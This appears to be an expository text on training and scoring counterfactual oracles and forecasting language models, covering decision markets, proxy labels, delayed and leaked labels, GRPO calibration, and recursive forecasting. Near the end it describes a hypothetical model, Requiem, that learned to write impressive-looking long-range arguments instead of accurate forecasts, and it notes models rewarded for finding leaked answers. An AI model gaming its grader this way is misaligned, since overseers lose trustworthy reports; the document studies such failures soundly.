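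*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance, and it pays experts for improving on the current forecast. An expert who believes the true figures are 70% and 80% earns nothing by reporting them honestly, because the manager hires B, and the expert agrees with the existing forecast for B. If the expert instead raises A's figure to 70% and pushes B's below that, the manager hires A and the expert is paid for improving A's forecast.

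They prove that honest forecasts are always an expert's best choice only if every action keeps some chance of being taken, whatever the forecasts say. The payment for an action a can then be

S = s / d_a

where s is an ordinary proper score and d_a is the probability of choosing a. When the expert works out the expected payment, d_a cancels, so making an action more likely gains nothing. In a later paper, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare evenly if any question might be marked and the marks for unlikely questions count for more.

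A counterfactual oracle is a simple case of this. Alice can either read the answer or leave it sealed, and she asks only what happens if she leaves it sealed. That action needs a positive probability, which is ε. Since ε doesn't depend on the answer, dividing by it is optional. In a decision market, the probabilities depend on the forecasts, so the division is necessary.

Dividing by the probability also makes rare actions expensive to score. If the largest ordinary payment for an action is £100 and the manager's budget is £10,000, the manager has to take that action at least 1% of the time. As the probability approaches zero, the possible loss grows without limit. Chen and colleagues doubt that people would believe a manager who promised to risk hiring the slower developer. People might similarly doubt Alice's promise to leave an answer sealed when she badly needs it.

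Simultaneous reports can sometimes create the uncertainty without a random draw. In the setting that *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes, experts report without seeing one another's reports, so none of them can tell which decision will follow. Under certain conditions, this lets the decision maker follow a fixed rule.

#### Scoring against a proxy

Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, avoid random decisions by scoring experts on a substitute for the outcome. The decision maker holds a private signal about an action, and the experts forecast that signal. In their simulations the signal is 1 with probability 2/3 if the action would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. An action with success probability p therefore gives a signal of 1 with probability

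x = (1 + p) / 3

A forecast of x = 0.6 means p = 0.8.

Alice could do something similar with an analyst's verdict, recorded before anyone reads the oracle's answer. She could then score every answer and still read it. These proxy labels are noisier than true outcomes, because p = 3x − 1 triples any error in x. At p = 0.8, about 13.5 proxy labels carry as much information as one true label. At ε = 0.01 she would collect 100 proxies for every true label, so the proxies would still give her much more information. But she has to know how often the analyst is right, and if she misjudges that, more proxies will not correct the error.

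#### Large, rare payments

Chen and colleagues assume that experts are *risk-neutral*, meaning they care only about their average payment. A risk-averse expert would accept a lower average payment to avoid large swings, so large, rare payments give them a reason to report a forecast that differs from what they believe.

For example, a forecaster might have £1,000, believe that an event is 80% likely, and value wealth by its logarithm, a standard model of risk aversion. The forecaster receives £10 × (1 − squared error) / ε with probability ε, so the average pay for a given forecast is the same at every ε.

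| Scoring probability | Largest payment | Forecast that the forecaster prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10 | 79.9% |
| 0.01 | £1,000 | 75% |
| 0.001 | £10,000 | 70% |

Moving the forecast towards 50% makes the payment depend less on whether the event happens. This is hardly worth doing when the payments are small compared with the forecaster's wealth, but it is worthwhile when they are as large as that wealth.

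An oracle trained by gradient descent has no wealth to protect, but a common safeguard can distort its forecasts in much the same way. Developers often cap the size of an adjustment so that one unusual example can't upset the network. Suppose the cap treats any error above 2,000 as 2,000. Share-price errors never come near that. If the designers multiply every scored error by 100, though, the cap takes effect at a true error of 20. The rare price of 40 then pulls the forecast down with a force of 20 instead of 54, and the forecast settles where

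0.9 × (100 − o) = 0.1 × 20

which is about 97.8 instead of 94. If the designers leave out the weight and raise the learning rate after the cap instead, the oracle still learns to forecast 94.

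## Questions whose answers arrive late

A scored episode can't train the oracle until the true answer is known. That takes a few days for Friday's share price and could take decades for a question about the climate, and some questions are never answered.

### What makes a question scorable

The *resolution* of a question is the moment when its true answer becomes known. A question can be scored only if it resolves, its wording defines in advance what counts as each answer, and a program can look up the result in a source chosen beforehand. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) gives a good example: whether the Trump administration would formally announce by the end of February 2026 that it was suspending or ending its 50% tariffs on Indian goods. "Will relations between the two countries improve?" doesn't meet these conditions because it names no event, source or date.

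Some questions resolve only if somebody acts. In Armstrong and O'Rorke's example, the question is whether a medical treatment will work, and people have to test the treatment whenever the oracle's answer is hidden. If Alice asks about 1,000 treatments a year and ε is 0.01, she has to run about ten trials a year without the oracle's advice, including trials of treatments that look hopeless. She also has to define "work", perhaps as a higher share of patients alive after five years, and then wait at least five years for each label.

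The program that looks up the result can be a language model. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses one that reads later news and decides whether the event happened. This model never sees the forecast. Its mistakes add noise to the labels, but the forecast can't cause them, as it could if the model graded the forecast's wording.

Scorable answers can also be names. Armstrong and O'Rorke give a rule for an oracle that reports the most likely answer, x, and its probability, o. In its simplest form, the reward is 2o − o² if x is right and −o² if it is wrong. If x has probability p, the expected reward is

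2op − o²

This is highest at o = p, where it equals p². So the oracle does best by naming the most likely answer and reporting its true probability.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with the same rule on questions such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. The model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because a correct but unconfident guess scores very little. When they added a bonus of 1 for a correct answer, the share of these "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The bonus doesn't change the best confidence to report, since the expected score, p + 2op − o², is still highest at o = p.

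### What happens during the wait

Suppose the draw selects a forecast of a share price one year ahead. The answer has to stay hidden for the whole year, and so does every other answer about the same price. If Alice wants a new forecast each week, she asks 52 questions about one outcome. If each question has its own draw, the chance that all 52 answers stay hidden is ε⁵², which is effectively zero.

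Making one draw for the whole series raises the chance to ε, but Alice then gets no forecasts for a year if the series is scored. She can't postpone the draw until the oracle has given all 52 answers, because she wants to read the first one now. By the second week, the oracle may be able to infer from the news whether anyone published its first forecast. If so, the random-selection guarantee covers only the first forecast of each series.

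Meanwhile, the oracle keeps learning from other labels. When the price arrives, the sealed answer shows how good the oracle was a year ago, not how good it is now. For training, the program can put the old question to the current version and move its answer towards the label. It then has to keep a year of later news out of the oracle's input, and the oracle may already have learned the outcome from other training. Even without these leaks, the label describes the past year, so if interest rates have since doubled, their full effect won't appear in a label for another year.

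### How long it takes to collect enough labels

With q questions a day, the draw selects about εq of them. If each label arrives D days after its answer, collecting m labels takes about

m/(εq) + D days

The table applies this to 1,000 labels at ε = 0.01.

| Questions a day | Time to select 1,000 answers | Total if labels take a week | Total if labels take a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 years | 27 years | 28 years |
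| 100 | 2.7 years | 2.8 years | 3.7 years |
| 1,000 | 100 days | 107 days | 465 days |
| 10,000 | 10 days | 17 days | 375 days |

Someone who asks ten questions a day should use a much larger ε. If they seal every answer at first, they will have 1,000 labels after 100 days plus the delay D. At 10,000 questions a day, the time needed to collect labels depends mostly on the delay and hardly on ε. If labels take a year, people will read about 3.6 million answers before the first label arrives.

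The total number of questions can also be misleading, because the oracle learns little about elections from a label about a share price. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses US presidential elections to illustrate how rare comparable events can be. With one forecast per election and ε = 0.01, the program would score a presidential forecast once every 400 years on average.

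#### What delay costs a learner

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that the effect of late labels on a learner's regret depends on how the outcomes arise. Delay adds to the regret if the outcomes come from a fixed random process, because the learner starts late and then catches up, but it multiplies the regret if the outcomes can be the worst possible for the learner.

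A simple construction shows where the multiplication comes from. If every label arrives d rounds late, designers can run d + 1 separate learners in rotation, so that each has its label before its next turn. Each learner handles n/(d + 1) of the n rounds. If one learner's regret grows as the square root of its number of rounds, the total is

(d + 1) · √(n/(d + 1)) = √((d + 1)n)

which is √(d + 1) times the regret without delay.

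For a counterfactual oracle, only scored episodes count as rounds. About εqD sealed answers are waiting for labels at any time, and T days contain εqT scored episodes. Ignoring constants, the excess error per question is therefore about

√(D/T + 1/(εqT))

Asking more questions or raising ε reduces only the second term. Over ten years at ten questions a day, with ε = 0.01, that term is about 0.003. The delay term, D/T, is 0.002 if labels take a week to arrive but 0.1 if they take a year. In this worst case, the world can change so much within a year that no number of year-old labels would make up for the change.

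*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) divides the regret differently, into the regret without delay and a part that depends on how far the learner's predictions drift before feedback arrives. Delay adds less regret for an oracle that changes its forecasts slowly, but such an oracle adapts more slowly when conditions change.

### When only some questions resolve

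Random selection makes the scored episodes representative of all episodes, but training can use only the ones that have resolved. If E is the event that an episode is selected for scoring and V is the event that its label arrives in time, the training loss is an average over episodes in both E and V. Because random selection has no effect on V, the episodes used in training may still be unrepresentative.

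Suppose 60% of Alice's questions resolve within a month and the oracle gets 5% of them wrong, while the other 40% take decades and it gets 30% of those wrong. Its true error rate is 15%, but its error rate on the scored episodes is 5%. Weighting can't correct this, because the slow questions have no labels yet.

When a question resolves can also depend on its answer. Suppose Alice holds 1,000 sealed forecasts, each about whether a different company will fail within four years, and 200 of the companies will fail, at a steady rate. After one year, 50 companies have failed and their questions have resolved as "yes". None has resolved as "no", because the other companies could still fail. An oracle trained on these 50 labels would learn to predict that every company will fail.

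*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in tests that use past events. Someone in 2021 might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that a test from 2025 includes the question can deduce that the answer is "no". A forecaster could deduce the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, in this way.

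Their remedy is to wait until every possible answer to a question could be verified before using it. For Alice, this means holding back all 1,000 labels, including those for companies that failed in the first week, until the four years are over. She should also decide in advance how to score a company that merges with another before the deadline, because dropping such cases would bring back the same bias on a smaller scale.

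### Training on questions from the past

Designers can avoid the wait by using questions that have already resolved. The labels are then independent of the model's answers without any sealing. Chandak and colleagues generated about 52,000 questions from past news articles because waiting for events would be too slow.

These labels describe a world in which the oracle did not exist. Erasing a forecast withholds one answer from people who are used to getting them. The two situations may differ if investors have come to depend on the oracle.

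#### How answers leak into the questions

A more immediate danger is that the model already has access to the outcome, so training rewards it for finding the answer rather than for forecasting. Chandak and colleagues found that more than 40% of the questions they selected contained the answer in their own text. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. Training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter gave better results than training on 30,000 from which they had removed only the leaked answers.

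Small leaks reduce a forecast's error disproportionately. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leak as moving the forecast a fraction w of the way from its leak-free value to the outcome, which multiplies the squared error by (1 − w)². If the leak-free forecast is 0.6 and the event happens, a leak that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 0.8, cuts the squared error by three quarters, from 0.16 to 0.04.

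Such leaks are hard to detect from scores alone. The usual test is whether a model does better on older questions, whose outcomes might be in its training data. Zhang and Stadie gave five leading models only questions that resolved after their training data ended, and four still did better on the older of these questions because they knew more about the period just after their training. The result also shows how quickly a model's knowledge becomes outdated when it stops learning.

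Search engines also leak later information into results restricted by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages dated before 2020 and got results about US politics, although the date had no special political meaning until 2021. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly archives of news and withheld articles from the last month before each question resolved.

Questions written with hindsight are also biased because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question in the Daily Oracle benchmark, the source of the earlier figures on declining accuracy, is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of the benchmark's true-or-false questions correctly.

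#### Language models trained on outcomes

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on questions of this kind. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Mantic's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026) describes a model that receives research prepared in advance. The models in *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) search for evidence themselves.

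Most of the results in the table are Brier scores, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.25. Ye and colleagues add up the squared gaps for all the options in each question, so their scores are on a larger scale. Higher is better for Mantic's score, which is 0 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight.

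| Study | Training questions | Timing of forecasts | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | 10,000 from Polymarket and 100,000 synthetic | A random date while the question was open | 0.215 before training, 0.190 after; betting market 0.151 |
| Chandak and colleagues | About 52,000 from news | News withheld for the last month | Better Brier score than a model 15 times larger |
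| Turtel and colleagues (2026) | 5,120 from news | Days to several weeks ahead | 0.247 before, 0.179 after |
| Mantic | About 10,000 | Questions from August 2024 to December 2025 | 38.6 before, 45.8 after |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 events | Several dates for each event | 0.731 before, 0.626 after |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 from Polymarket | 7 to 90 days ahead | 0.254 after; Claude Opus 4.5 0.256 |

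The models made their training forecasts after the events were over, so nobody had read the forecasts before the outcomes. The projects are therefore offline supervised training in which every episode is held out. They show that outcomes alone can teach a model to forecast better, but not how such a model performs when people act on its forecasts. Turtel and colleagues (2026) say they did not evaluate feedback from live use.

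Afifi and colleagues' result is less impressive than the comparison with Claude suggests, because always answering 50% would have beaten both models. They chose questions on which the betting market was undecided and hid the market price from the models. The market scored 0.189. AI forecasting is generally much better than this. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), the best models probably now match the most accurate human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark.

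Ye and colleagues also tried to get more from each late outcome by having their model forecast the same event on several dates and scoring every forecast against the final result. Compared with training on one date per event, this lowered the Brier score from 0.668 to 0.626. The score fell by 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days ahead but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. A counterfactual oracle could use this method too, if all the forecasts in a scored series stayed hidden.

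#### A proper rule that training can spoil

A common training method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), generates several forecasts for the same question and compares each forecast's score with the group's average. The standard version divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Ye and colleagues prove that this division can change which forecast the training favours, even when the scoring rule is proper.

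Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8 and the model's forecasts cluster closely around 0.8. If the event happens, the squared errors vary little between forecasts. If it doesn't happen, they vary four times as much. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives four times as much relative weight to the cases where the event happens. Training then favours odds of 16:1 instead of 4:1, which corresponds to a forecast of about 0.94. Once the forecasts reach 0.94, the same calculation gives 0.98, and so on towards certainty.

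Turtel and colleagues (2025) found that 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with the division, compared with 7.9% without it. The reward formula is equivalent to supervised learning only with raw scores or a scaling that does not depend on the outcome.

### Judgements and later forecasts as labels

If the true answer will arrive too late, designers can train the oracle on a label that arrives sooner. In Christiano's counterfactual oversight, the label is a person's verdict, which can come hours or days after the decision. The designers control this delay, but the oracle learns to predict the verdict rather than the event. For a question about the climate in 2060, it would learn which forecasts today's experts find plausible.

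Armstrong and O'Rorke discuss judgement for their other design, an oracle that can only choose from a short list of safe answers. Alice asks it which research project is most likely to succeed. She funds the project it names and a random alternative, then judges, even if only subjectively, how much better the recommended project turned out. This method requires her to act on the answer, so a counterfactual oracle can't use it directly. Alice could instead ask the counterfactual oracle to forecast a rating for every project. Whenever the answer stays hidden, she would fund a random project and score only the forecast for that project.

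Lee and colleagues suggest using a later forecast as the label for an earlier one when no outcome exists yet. The later forecast can come from a betting market or from the model itself. This also works for questions too vague to resolve, such as whether ChatGPT had a positive effect on English education.

A later forecast can be a less noisy label than the final outcome. Suppose an event now has a 50% chance, and news next month will move the chance to either 80% or 20%. The outcome, recorded as 1 or 0, has a variance of 0.25 around today's correct forecast, while next month's forecast has a variance of only 0.09. The oracle would need about a third as many of these later forecasts for the same precision, provided they are right on average. If they are systematically too high, the oracle will learn to forecast too high as well.

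### Recursive forecasting

In *Recursive forecasting*, a post published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, Arun builds a chain of such labels. The post describes a hypothetical model called Requiem, whose forecasts are excellent up to a month ahead but unreliable beyond that. Training could check only the short forecasts against reality, and graded the long ones on how good they looked at the time. Requiem therefore learned to write impressive arguments about distant events instead of accurate forecasts.

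Arun's remedy for a November election works as follows.

1. On 7 August, the model predicts what it will forecast on 7 September.
2. On 7 September, it predicts what it will forecast on 7 October. This answer is the label for the August one.
3. On 7 October, it forecasts the election result. This answer is the label for the September one.
4. On 7 November, the result is known and becomes the label for the October forecast.

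If V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the three forecasts and F is the result, a model that predicts each label correctly on average gives

V₁ = 𝔼(V₂) = 𝔼(V₃) = 𝔼(F)

where each expectation uses what is known in August. Predicting its own next forecast is then the same as predicting the election. This depends on the last label being the truth, because otherwise the model could give any answer it liked as long as it kept repeating it.

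The scheme closely resembles *temporal difference learning*, a reinforcement learning method that uses later estimates to correct earlier ones. Its update rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the current estimate, V(s′) is the next one, α is the learning rate, r is any reward received in between, and γ discounts the future. In the election example r is 0 and γ is 1, so the update moves the August forecast towards the September one. Temporal difference learning teaches a system how to predict, but Arun means recursive forecasting to give an already capable model a reason to predict well.

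If the model can't yet forecast at all, its September answer is useless as a label. Its one-month forecasts improve only after a month, when the first results arrive. Its two-month forecasts can start to improve a month later, when the one-month forecasts are good enough to label them. For such a model, the first useful label for a forecast k months ahead still takes k months, so the method saves time only if the short forecasts are already good.

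Errors can also build up along the chain. Suppose a slight bias towards optimistic answers adds 2 percentage points to each forecast. The October forecast is then 2 points too high. The September forecast, which predicts the October one, is 4 points too high, and the August forecast is 6 points too high. Arun calculates that this bias grows linearly under the Brier score but exponentially under a logarithmic score. Training works against the bias by penalising each forecast that exceeds its label. Ye and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring every forecast against the final outcome, but they have to wait for that outcome.

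#### If people read the intermediate forecasts

Recursive forecasting does not hide any answers, and Arun warns that it can produce self-confirming predictions. In the post's example, several AI companies ask whether their competitors will stay cautious. The model forecasts that they will speed up, each company decides that it can't risk falling behind, and the forecast comes true.

Sealing only the August forecast would keep it from influencing its label, the September forecast, provided that the September model has no access to it either. The label would be independent in that narrow sense. But if voters read the September and October forecasts, the August forecast describes an election that those forecasts have influenced. The September forecast's own label, the October forecast, is not independent, because voters may change their minds after reading the September forecast, and the October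 forecast will reflect any change.

To learn what would happen if no forecasts were published, Alice has to keep all three answers hidden. With separate draws at ε = 0.01, this happens in one case in a million. A single draw in August, made after the first answer, raises the chance to one in a hundred. Such rare scoring may not ruin the method, since Arun thinks it might work almost as well if the model believes it will be rewarded only some of the time.

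A single draw still protects only the August forecasts. When the oracle answers in September, either people have read its first forecast or nobody has read it for the past month, and the program scores the September answer only in the second case. Alice can partly fill this gap by starting new chains in September on elections she has not yet asked the oracle to forecast.
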